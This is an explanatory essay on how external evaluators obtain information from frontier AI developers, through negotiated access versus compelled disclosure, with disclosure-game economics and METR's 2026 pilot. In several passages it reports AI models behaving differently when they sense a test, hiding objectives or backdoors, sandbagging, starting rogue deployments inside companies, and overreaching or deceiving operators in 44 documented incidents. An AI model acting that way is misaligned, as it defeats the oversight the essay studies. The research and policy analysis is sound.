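# Negotiated Access and Compelled Disclosure: How Outside Evaluators Get Information from Frontier AI Developers

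## What outside evaluators need from developers and the two ways to get it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains it, holds most of what anyone needs to judge its safety: the model itself, its training data, internal test results and records of what it has done in use. External evaluators are people and organisations outside the developer who assess its models, safeguards or practices, or an incident involving one of its systems. They get the developer's information either by agreement or because a law or court order requires the developer to disclose it.

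Outside evaluators' work goes by several names. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or of the company that runs it. They define a frontier AI audit as doing both, using deep access to non-public information. They judged that such auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they counted a few reviews as early examples of its lowest grade.

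### Who the evaluators are

The best-known independent groups are small and specialised. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Irregular, a company, runs cybersecurity evaluations. Governments also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the defence think tank RUSI. AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both countries belong to NAAIMES, a network of ten members that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (NAAIMES, 2026).

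Commercial auditors are newer to the field, and people disagree about how much to leave to them. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision, roughly as in finance, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. They acknowledge, citing Enron and Wirecard, that auditors who depend on a few large clients for income can miss catastrophic failures. Academics make up the remaining group. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators of any kind work with the same public access as an ordinary user.

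The information an evaluator needs depends on the job. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes three jobs, which are confirming the developer's own tests, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and providing expertise the developer lacks. To repeat a developer's test, an evaluator may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Independent testing takes more hands-on time with the model. In every case the Forum recommends "only the minimum information necessary", but this principle doesn't settle who decides what is necessary.

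### What each kind of information lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator who can only send prompts and read the answers has black-box access. This is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, for example by getting it to write working attack code. But if the model doesn't produce the code, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether it lacks the skill, was trained to refuse, or was blocked by a filter outside the model. Developers can help rule out some of these explanations by switching off the filters and providing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Even then, evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so they could still miss a capability.

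Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, the chain of thought, helps an evaluator tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a real limit on the model's ability. Models sometimes write in it that they are probably being tested, and their behaviour can change with such remarks. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which the rate of covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. Ordinary query access does not allow evaluators to edit a model's reasoning in this way.

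A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Detecting this requires access to the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview, it found unwritten awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. An outsider with access only to the chains of thought would have seen the lower figure. Apollo Research evaluates models for a living and has an interest in deeper access, but Anthropic made this measurement itself.

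Training records let an evaluator infer what a model may have learned, for instance how much material on pathogens got past the developer's filters. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. We can't tell from this result whether the successful team needed the weights, the training data, or both.

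To find out what a model did on a particular day, an evaluator also needs incident logs: the prompts, actions and messages that the developer's systems recorded at the time. To answer questions about the company, an evaluator needs governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues include both in the access an auditor should have, and they warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from a test of one component. Written policies are a weak substitute for interviews because, as the Frontier Model Forum itself notes, documentation represents intended designs and may not match what operates in practice.

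### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time, which evaluators and developers often treat as a single quantity called "access". It then defines three levels, each of which includes everything in the level below. The last column of the table gives a question that each level leaves open.

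| Level | Model access | Information | Time | A question still out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries, raw chain of thought, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Minimal: topics excluded from training, system prompt, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | What could the model do after someone retrained it on harmful material? |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's data) and the probabilities behind each word | Substantial: adds detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Does the model recognise a test without writing so? |
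| AL3 | White-box: adds full access to activations and gradients | Comprehensive: adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Did managers release the model over the objections of their own safety staff? |

Evaluators have often had less than even AL1 access. Apollo Research and the British AISI had about a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, compared with the 20 days taken from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, though they thought developers could clearly provide AL2. They worked from public reports, so unpublished arrangements may have gone further.

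In their view, a developer can only partly make up for withholding one kind of access by giving more of another. Richer information can save time, but a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

### How far data and compute can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested how well one auditing resource can substitute for another. They trained a small neural network, the probe, to stand in for the auditor, and varied three resources: how far into the target model the probe had access (*ℓ*), how many queries or transcripts it had (*n*), and how many parameters it had (*p*). They use *p* to measure compute, so "compute" here means the sophistication of the auditor's tool, not the computation needed to run the target. For each combination *r* = (*ℓ*, *n*, *p*), they kept the best score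 across probe designs, *P*(*r*). Combinations with equal scores form a level curve, which shows how much of one resource makes up for a loss of another, such as how much extra data an auditor needs to offset reduced access. *P*(*r*) is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might score higher.

They ran three audits. One estimated the fairness gap of 1,650 small classifiers, that is, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

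Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 0]|

For all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already has.

In another audit, the developer cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. The detection score is the probability that the probe ranks a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. Averaged over the other resources, access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 to the detection score, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer added 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100.

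The remaining audit looked for lies told by four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. These scores overstate how well the method works, because probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds, and more training data often made performance on those other kinds worse.

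Goyal and colleagues conclude that developers and auditors can bargain, substituting more data or compute for access that a developer will not give. That seems right for output statistics like the fairness gap. I am much more hesitant to accept the trade when the developer might be supplying false answers, because in that case the experiment's auditor learned nothing from outputs alone. The experiment also used tiny classifiers, with five input features each, and nobody yet knows how this tradeoff looks for a frontier model.

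### Negotiated access and compelled disclosure

Negotiated access is access that a developer grants by agreement and could lawfully refuse. The access agreement, usually a contract or memorandum, sets what the evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may publish. Brundage and colleagues report that these contracts are mostly custom and confidential, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

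Compelled disclosure is handing over information under a legal duty backed by a penalty or court order. The duty may come from a statute, a regulator's order or a subpoena, which is a court-enforceable demand for documents or testimony.

Negotiated access and compelled disclosure usually provide information to different recipients. Compelled information goes to a state body or to the opposing party in a lawsuit. It reaches an independent evaluator only if the state body appoints one, as the European Commission may under the AI Act, or if the law requires the developer to undergo an audit, as some American statutes do. A regulator can therefore obtain a developer's complete records without METR or Apollo Research learning what they contain.

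### Four rights that "access" can mean

Under either route, an evaluator may have the right to see information but not to check that it is complete, keep it, or publish the evaluation's findings.

Completeness is the hardest to secure. An evaluator can study every document a developer provides and still not know what was left out. For METR's assessment of one OpenAI model, OpenAI provided an attestation, a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This has some value because a company takes a risk by signing a false statement, but METR was still relying on OpenAI's word. Brundage and colleagues address this problem with a four-level scale of assurance, which runs from audits that lean heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that can rule out material deception by the company. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally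 out of reach for now.

The right to keep covers both evidence and access to the model. An evaluator who wants to repeat a test after a critic challenges it needs the same version of the model, even if the developer has since replaced it. Security practice, however, favors limiting how long access lasts. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access for replication, but also list accounts that expire automatically among the safeguards developers can use. Hurel and colleagues name "access persistence" as one of seven security risks of letting evaluators in. Both concerns are reasonable, and an access agreement has to reconcile them.

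METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude is the clearest warning about how agreements with developers can limit what evaluators publish. The testers worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. In OpenAI's case, they also could neither fine-tune the model nor test the final version. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit. Outsiders who heard only that independent experts had examined GPT-4 could easily have assumed that the testers had more access and more freedom to report. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which is Canadian government guidance, asks evaluators to maximise transparency by default, but they can do so only as far as their agreements with developers permit.

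### Durability and enforceability

Durability and enforceability distinguish a good access arrangement from one that only looks good when it is signed. Durability is whether access continues after an unwelcome finding or a change in leadership or politics. Enforceability is what can be done, and by whom, when a developer refuses access or gives only part of it.

An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. A developer may honour an informal promise for years even though nobody could force it to. A contract may bind the developer until it expires, after which the developer can decline to renew it. A statutory power can survive several changes of chief executive and still go unused if the government loses interest. It also matters who can act when a developer doesn't comply. An evaluator with a negotiated agreement can often do little more than withdraw, and say why if the agreement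 allows it. Under a statute, the power to act usually belongs to a regulator, so an evaluator who suspects that records are missing may first have to persuade an official to ask for them.

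## Why developers withhold information, and what makes them disclose it

Developers have five main reasons to keep information from outside evaluators: security, trade secrets, liability, reputation and, in some cases, an upcoming sale of shares. A useful test of a reason's legitimacy is whether the reason still holds when the evaluator has promised secrecy and can keep that promise.

Security is the strongest of the five reasons for withholding information. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a published description of how to get past a filter helps attackers as well as researchers. These are good reasons to control where evaluators work and what they publish, but weaker reasons to refuse a vetted evaluator access, since the developer can often have that person work on its premises and equipment.

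It is also fair for a developer to keep its training methods and data sources secret from competitors. Evaluators often work with several rival developers and could accidentally carry an idea from one to another, so a promise of confidentiality only partly addresses this risk. But the secret is usually the method, and a competitor can seldom learn how to build a model from the result of a dangerous-capability test.

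Fear of liability is harder to judge as a reason for withholding information. Confidential talks with lawyers deserve protection, and a company has some reason to fear that a hasty internal memo will be treated in court as an admission of fault. Aviation and banking laws partly solve this problem by protecting some of what firms disclose. Even without such protection, fear of liability doesn't justify hiding evidence of harm from the people harmed. Concern for reputation justifies only a chance to correct errors before an evaluator publishes.

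A share sale gives owners a direct financial reason to delay bad news. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a simple securities market in which more favourable news about a company's prospects always leads to a higher share price. Wanting a higher sale price is the least defensible motive for withholding information, because the buyers are among those who need it. Securities rules may limit what a company can announce around a sale, but they don't give it a reason to withhold a finding from an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential.

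Economists also distinguish between proprietary and nonproprietary information. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. Both a secret training method and a finding that would scare off customers fit this definition, so calling information proprietary explains why a developer would withhold it but not whether withholding it is justified. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined the more puzzling case of managers who withhold news, such as an earnings forecast, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings.

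### The unravelling argument

Developers would disclose despite most of these motives if outsiders treated silence as bad news. Milgrom made this argument in 1981, as did Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Firms with the best news would disclose first, then those with the next best, and so on, a process economists call unravelling.

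Grossman's example is a seller with a box that could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but can say as much or as little as he likes. If he says the box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have earned more by saying so. The seller therefore does best to state the full number unless the box is empty, in which case he gains nothing by speaking.

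The general proof works by contradiction. Suppose a seller whose product is worth 80 to buyers makes the same vague statement as one whose product is worth 40. Buyers can't tell the two apart, so they offer something in between, say 60. The better seller can get 80 by proving his product's quality, so he does, and buyers learn that anyone still making the vague statement has the product worth 40. In a larger group of sellers making the same vague statement, the best remaining seller always has the same reason to prove his quality, until only the worst is left.

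Grossman wanted the hardest case for disclosure, so he assumed a single seller with no hope of repeat business. If competitors can enter freely, it is fairly obvious that sellers will disclose, because good sellers want to distinguish themselves from bad ones. More surprisingly, a monopolist with a poor product also ends up telling the truth.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. Let *θ* be the product's quality, *x* the full data and *r*(*x*) the salesman's report. He can always show everything, so he will choose a partial report only if it leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full data would:

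E[*θ* | *x*] ≤ E[*θ* | *r*(*x*)] for every *x*

A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so the buyer's estimate of the product's value has the same mean, over all possible data, whether the salesman reports selectively or discloses everything. If selective reporting never lowers the estimate, the two estimates must be equal in every case. The salesman may therefore leave out only information that would not have changed the purchase.

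Milgrom required the buyer to act in his own interest after any report, even an unexpected one. This rules out an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. The condition can't be taken for granted with safety reports, because developers have little reason to write good ones if the public never reads them.

Milgrom meant his "persuasion games" to cover regulated firms and their regulators as well as salesmen. His argument implies that if customers, investors and officials assumed that every unpublished test had the worst possible result, every frontier AI developer except the one with the worst model would publish. The government would then not have to require disclosure, as long as it prohibited lying.

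### Where the argument breaks down

Firms don't behave as the unravelling argument implies. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association strongly opposed a rule requiring restaurants in Los Angeles County to display their hygiene grades, although by that argument only the dirtiest restaurants had anything to lose.

The argument depends first on firms telling the truth. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* states explicitly that antifraud laws must be strong enough to keep sellers from making false statements. Anyone can check a seller's count of apples, but few people outside a developer can check its claim that staff searched thoroughly for a dangerous capability and found none, even when the developer attests to it.

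Grossman proposed that when buyers can't check quality, a warranty that pays out if the product fails can substitute for disclosure. If the product is worth *b*₁ to the buyer when it works and *b*₂ when it doesn't, a full warranty pays *w* = *b*₁ − *b*₂, and the buyer no longer needs to know how likely failure is. A seller who offers less reveals that he gains by leaving the risk with the buyer, so buyers refuse, and even a monopolist ends up offering the full warranty. A developer could in principle offer something similar by accepting liability for harm its model causes. But a warranty works only if people can observe the failure and the seller can pay for it. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and many victims would never have been its customers.

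#### Costly disclosure

Disclosure also costs a firm something. Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when this cost is fixed, a firm discloses its news only if the news is better than some threshold, and that the threshold rises with the cost (recounted in Richardson 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

A simple example shows how quickly the share of silent developers grows as disclosure costs rise. Suppose that developers' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and that disclosure costs *c*. A developer at the threshold *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and the average value of the silent group, *t*/2, by staying silent. Setting these equal gives *t* = 2*c*. At a cost of 10, the bottom fifth stay silent. At a cost of 30, three fifths do, and from 50 upwards nobody discloses.

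Disclosure can take staff time, require legal review or reveal a trade secret to competitors. Because a developer with decent results may stay silent for any of these reasons, outsiders can't tell it from one that is hiding bad results. This is a practical reason to make disclosure less burdensome, for instance by letting an evaluator see a document that the developer doesn't have to publish.

In a later paper, Verrecchia found that the disclosure threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. A developer can therefore withhold the result of a vague test with less harm to itself than the result of a precise one.

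#### Not knowing whether there is anything to disclose

Milgrom noted that his result assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping this assumption but left that to others. Dye's 1985 paper is the standard source for what happens without the assumption. If outsiders can't tell whether a firm has the information, its silence no longer proves that the news is bad.

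A developer can gain by withholding a bad test result if outsiders can't tell whether it ran the test. Suppose each developer's model is equally likely to be safe, which outsiders value at 100, or unsafe, which they value at 0. Suppose also that 60% of developers have run the decisive test, and that those with a good result publish it. The silent developers are then the 40% who never tested, whose models are worth 50 on average, and the 30% who got a bad result, whose models are worth nothing. Outsiders therefore value a silent developer's model at (0.4 × 50) / 0.7, or about 29, which is what a developer with a bad result gains by staying silent. If outsiders knew that 90% had run the test, it would gain only about 9, and if they knew that all had, it would gain nothing.

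A rule requiring developers to list the tests they have run, without the results, could restore much of the pressure to publish. It would also burden them less than full disclosure and would reveal few secrets. Someone would still need to check that the list was complete.

#### Limited attention and misplaced trust

Evaluators have limited time, and Milgrom worked out what happens when a buyer can take in only *k* of a seller's *N* observations. In equilibrium, the seller shows the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. If a developer had 50 test results and an evaluator had time for ten, the developer would show the best ten. A sensible evaluator wouldn't be fooled, but would learn only an upper limit on the other 40, not how bad they were, so it is better for the evaluator to choose the ten.

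People may also not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who had to act either way. Both players also stated their beliefs, so the study could check whether senders misjudged receivers or receivers misjudged silence.

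Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected to gain more from the receiver's response to silence, and their expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told unless they got repeated feedback.

A simple example shows why such a mistake keeps senders silent. Each sender has a secret score that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. Senders with a 1 or 2 say nothing, so the average score of silent senders is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.25, a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent, but that sender would disclose the score if receivers guessed 1.

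With frontier AI, the public gets little of the feedback that might correct this, because models change every few months and outsiders rarely learn afterwards what a developer left unpublished. The laboratory players had no journalists or professional analysts to interpret silence for them, so the result probably applies more to ordinary customers than to large investors. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. For AI, this could be as simple as a public table with a blank cell beside each test a developer declined to report.

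### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the terms of access change a developer's decision. Suppose an access agreement is worth $50 million to a developer, through customers' trust and useful technical advice. Partway through the assessment, the developer learns that the evaluator has found something that will cost the company $200 million once published. The law, if there is one, allows a fine of up to 3% of turnover, the ceiling the European Union's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models. The developer's turnover is $20 billion, and if it withholds the finding, a regulator has a 10% chance of detecting this.

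| Developer's choice | Expected result ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Under an agreement: stay until publication | 50 − 200 = −150 |
| Under an agreement: leave without the public knowing | 0 |
| Under an agreement: leave publicly, at a cost of *v* | −*v* |
| Under a legal duty: disclose | −200 |
| Under a legal duty: withhold | −(0.10 × 600) = −60 |

If the developer can leave the assessment without the public being told (a silent exit), it leaves. If the public would be told, it stays only when the suspicion and lost trust from leaving would cost it more than $150 million. An evaluator can do little on its own to raise that cost, which depends on whether customers and investors treat the departure as bad news. The behavior of receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests that many people would not.

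The purpose of a silent exit is to get developers to join. Let *q* be the probability, before the assessment starts, that it will turn up the damaging finding. A developer that can't afford to leave expects a payoff of 50 − 200*q* million dollars, so it joins only if *q* is below 25%. A developer with a silent exit expects 50(1 − *q*) million and joins whatever the risk. At *q* = 40%, the first developer expects to lose $30 million and the second expects to gain $30 million. The evaluator therefore gets a participant it would otherwise have lost, but the public gets a report only when the damaging finding doesn't turn up. METR's 2026 pilot with four developers, for example, included a silent exit.

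The legal duty in the example also fails to make the developer disclose, because withholding saves $200 million and costs only $60 million on average. A $600 million fine would outweigh the savings only if the chance of detection exceeded one third.

These results assume that the developer is risk-neutral (it cares only about the average outcome), that nobody faces criminal liability, that the regulator imposes the largest possible fine, and that the finding stays secret even if the regulator catches the developer. If detection brings both the fine and the $200 million loss, the chance of detection needed to induce disclosure falls to one quarter. If the finding stays secret but the regulator typically imposes half the maximum fine, the chance needed rises to two thirds. Executives who are cautious or could go to prison would disclose at a lower chance of detection.

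A share sale can outweigh all of these adjustments. Suppose the finding would cut a $500 billion valuation by 1%. Delaying it until after the sale would protect $5 billion of that valuation, more than eight times the maximum fine, so the owners might withhold it even if they were certain to be caught, as long as that happened late enough. The fine is based on turnover, so it can be small for a company valued mostly on what investors expect it to earn later.

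### Choosing not to know

A disclosure duty usually applies to information the developer has, so a developer that expects to have to disclose a test's results can avoid the duty by not running the test. In the worked example, skipping the test lowers the expected fine from $60 million to zero, because there is no record for the regulator to find.

Steven Shavell studied this problem in a 1994 paper on acquiring information before a sale. The earlier figures, with safe models worth 100 and unsafe ones worth 0, show how mandatory disclosure can remove the incentive to test. When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that tests has an even chance of proving its model safe and getting 100. Otherwise it can stay silent and get 29. It averages about 64, compared with 29 for a developer that doesn't test, so testing is worth about 36. If the law makes every tested developer publish its results, outsiders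 know that a silent developer hasn't tested, and they value its model at 50. A developer that tests gets 100 or 0, which also averages 50, so it gains nothing from testing and would not pay even a small fee for it.

In this version, the test result affects only what outsiders will pay. But a developer still has a reason to test if it can use the result to fix its model or if it fears an accident. Developers are most likely to skip tests whose results would mainly serve as evidence against them.

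In "Commons Ignorance" (2004), a related work on pollution and chemicals, Wendy Wagner argued that firms have little incentive to study the harms they cause when the findings could expose them to regulation and lawsuits. *Endogenizing Discretion in Disclosures* models a similar choice inside a company. A chief executive who worries about both the share price and confrontations with the employees' union sometimes does better by committing in advance not to gather information, because having the information may tempt the executive to use it in ways that defeat the original plan.

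Developers can avoid learning or recording bad results without cancelling a test. Staff could discuss a worrying result aloud instead of writing it down, delete logs early, or stop an experiment once it begins to look bad. A law can prevent some of this by requiring developers to run specified tests and keep the records. But a developer can still make only a weak attempt to draw out a capability in a required test, which produces a reassuring result. To detect this, an evaluator needs enough access to repeat the test.

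### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Negotiated access also gives evaluators who need the same developer's permission next year a reason to avoid publishing harsh findings. Suppose access is worth $2 million a year to an evaluator in fees, grants and scientific standing, and the developer renews it 90% of the time after a mild report but 50% after a harsh one. The harsh report would then cost the evaluator $800,000 on average.

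The evaluator can avoid this loss without lying. It can choose softer adjectives, put an embarrassing result in an appendix, give in sooner over a redaction, or spend its last few days on a test that is unlikely to cause trouble. Each choice may be defensible on its own, so the pressure is hard to prove from outside.

Reports can also soften because of which evaluators keep their access. If developers renew lenient evaluators and drop strict ones, the group with access becomes more lenient over time, even if every member is honest and none changes its mind. Readers who understand this will trust favourable reports less, including those from evaluators who would have published bad news. Honest evaluators therefore have their own reason to want access that doesn't depend on their last report, for example through a fixed term of several years or funding from someone other than the developer.

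### How the threat of compulsion can help

Compulsion discourages some voluntary testing, but it can also make voluntary disclosure more attractive. If a regulator will probably demand the information anyway, a developer may prefer to give it early to an evaluator it helped choose, while it still has time to fix and explain any problems.

The worked example gives a rough estimate of how likely a legal demand must be before the developer cooperates voluntarily. The estimate assumes that enforcement is strong enough for the developer to obey a demand. The developer loses $150 million if it cooperates. If it refuses, it loses $200 million when a demand comes and nothing when it doesn't, so it cooperates only if the chance of a demand is above 75%. If early cooperation gives the developer time to repair the fault, the damage from the finding might fall to $120 million. Cooperation would then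 cost $70 million after subtracting the value of the agreement, and a 35% chance of a demand would be enough.

The public may gain from this bargain if the developer uses the time to make the model safer, but it gains less if the smaller loss comes from vague wording or a long delay. The threat can also make silence less suspicious, because people who believe that the law punishes firms for hiding bad news may assume that a silent developer has none. Developers with good results would then have less reason to publish them.

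The threat of a legal demand also depends on enforcement. If the chance of detection is 10%, the developer in the example can withhold the finding when it receives a demand, at an expected cost of $60 million. Cooperating on the softer terms would cost it $70 million, so it would turn down the evaluator even if it knew a demand was coming.

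## METR's pilot with four developers, February to May 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models in early 2026, and none had the right to approve the public report that followed. No law required them to take part. A few months earlier, METR had announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it aimed to produce a first industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of frontier AI.

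METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run on their own inside a company without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment at the time, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's security and monitoring.

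### From agreement to publication

METR began by negotiating an agreement with each company. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR and helped structure and negotiate the pilot, so the companies did not dictate the terms alone.

The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR could not have measured some of this from outside. For example, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies told METR that none of their most capable models can carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Both answers bear on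 whether a company can catch a misbehaving agent by reading its chain of thought. METR partly checked them by measuring how well models performed on four benchmarks without reasoning.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report of more than 300 pages. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments and published it on 19 May.

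### What readers can infer from the result

METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave for any reason without the public knowing. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could read METR's findings and then leave. Four companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left.

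METR's staff would not have told them either. METR's confidentiality policy, as of February 2026, treats relationships with developers as sensitive information. Staff use animal codenames for unreleased models, and the policy warns them that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information by ruling out possibilities.

A hypothetical example shows how much information readers lose when developers can leave silently. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have a serious problem that an assessment would find. Half of the developers with a problem join, as do half of those without one, and every participant with a problem leaves once METR finds it. The public report then omits 60 developers, of which 50 never joined and 10 left. Of these 60, 20 have a serious problem, so a reader should estimate a one-in-three chance that any given missing developer has one. If departures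 were public, the reader would know that all 10 developers that left had a problem and that the other 50 each had a one-in-five chance, the same as developers overall.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that interesting supporting details were removed without any note, so readers can't treat a missing detail as evidence that nothing happened. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a May 2026 article in an advocacy newsletter, highlights the 44 incidents in which METR documented agents overreaching, deceiving their operators, or both. Companies had reported some of these incidents to METR privately and could have kept others out of the report, so 44 is safer to read as a minimum than as a total.

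METR set what it calls a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, so it may have accepted some that it thought unnecessary. The missing details METR describes supported its main claims, which suggests the published evidence is somewhat weaker than what METR saw.

In some cases METR also left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the core assessment. Careful authors often drop weak claims, but readers don't know whether METR was equally quick to drop weak claims that flattered a company. If it wasn't, the report makes the companies look a little better than the evidence did, and readers can infer little from a lack of criticism on some point.

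METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This makes the report much less useful to a customer or an official who wants to know which company is the most careless. It also weakens the market pressure that Grossman and Milgrom described, because readers can't tell a company with good safeguards from the others. Readers can compare the appendices on individual companies, but each company had a say in what its appendix left out.

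METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. A reader who trusts METR's judgement has good reason to accept the industry-wide finding, but has much less information for judging any one company.

### How METR's reviews of Anthropic differed

METR had already worked with Anthropic on a narrower task, criticising Anthropic's own arguments about risk in three reviews published between October 2025 and May 2026. In the pilot, METR made its own assessment.

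#### October 2025 and the assurance checklist

The first review covered sabotage risk, the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic described its risk report as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was low. Anthropic had shown METR the unredacted text alongside the version it planned to publish, so METR could tell readers that the missing material covered technical details of data filtering, training, differences between model generations and internal research. METR judged the redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked all of them, whereas the 2026 pilot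 gave readers no such marks.

METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which METR expected its analysis to depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain briefly. The assumptions included these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a capability relevant to the company's risk thresholds.
- The model had not received penalties for writing about scheming or deception in its chain of thought.
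- Nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming at any point in training.
- Anthropic knew of no other information essential to an accurate upper estimate of the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities that it had not shared with METR.

The last of these addresses completeness. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had completed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

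Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The checklist worked here because Anthropic rechecked its first answer. A dishonest developer could have repeated that answer, and METR would have had little evidence to contradict it. When METR released the review, it said that it had taken many claims on good faith and that its current practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The review came out seven months before the pilot report, but the pilot also relied on company statements that METR could only partly check.

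#### March 2026 and the five redactions

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again supplied the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. The public version had five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety.

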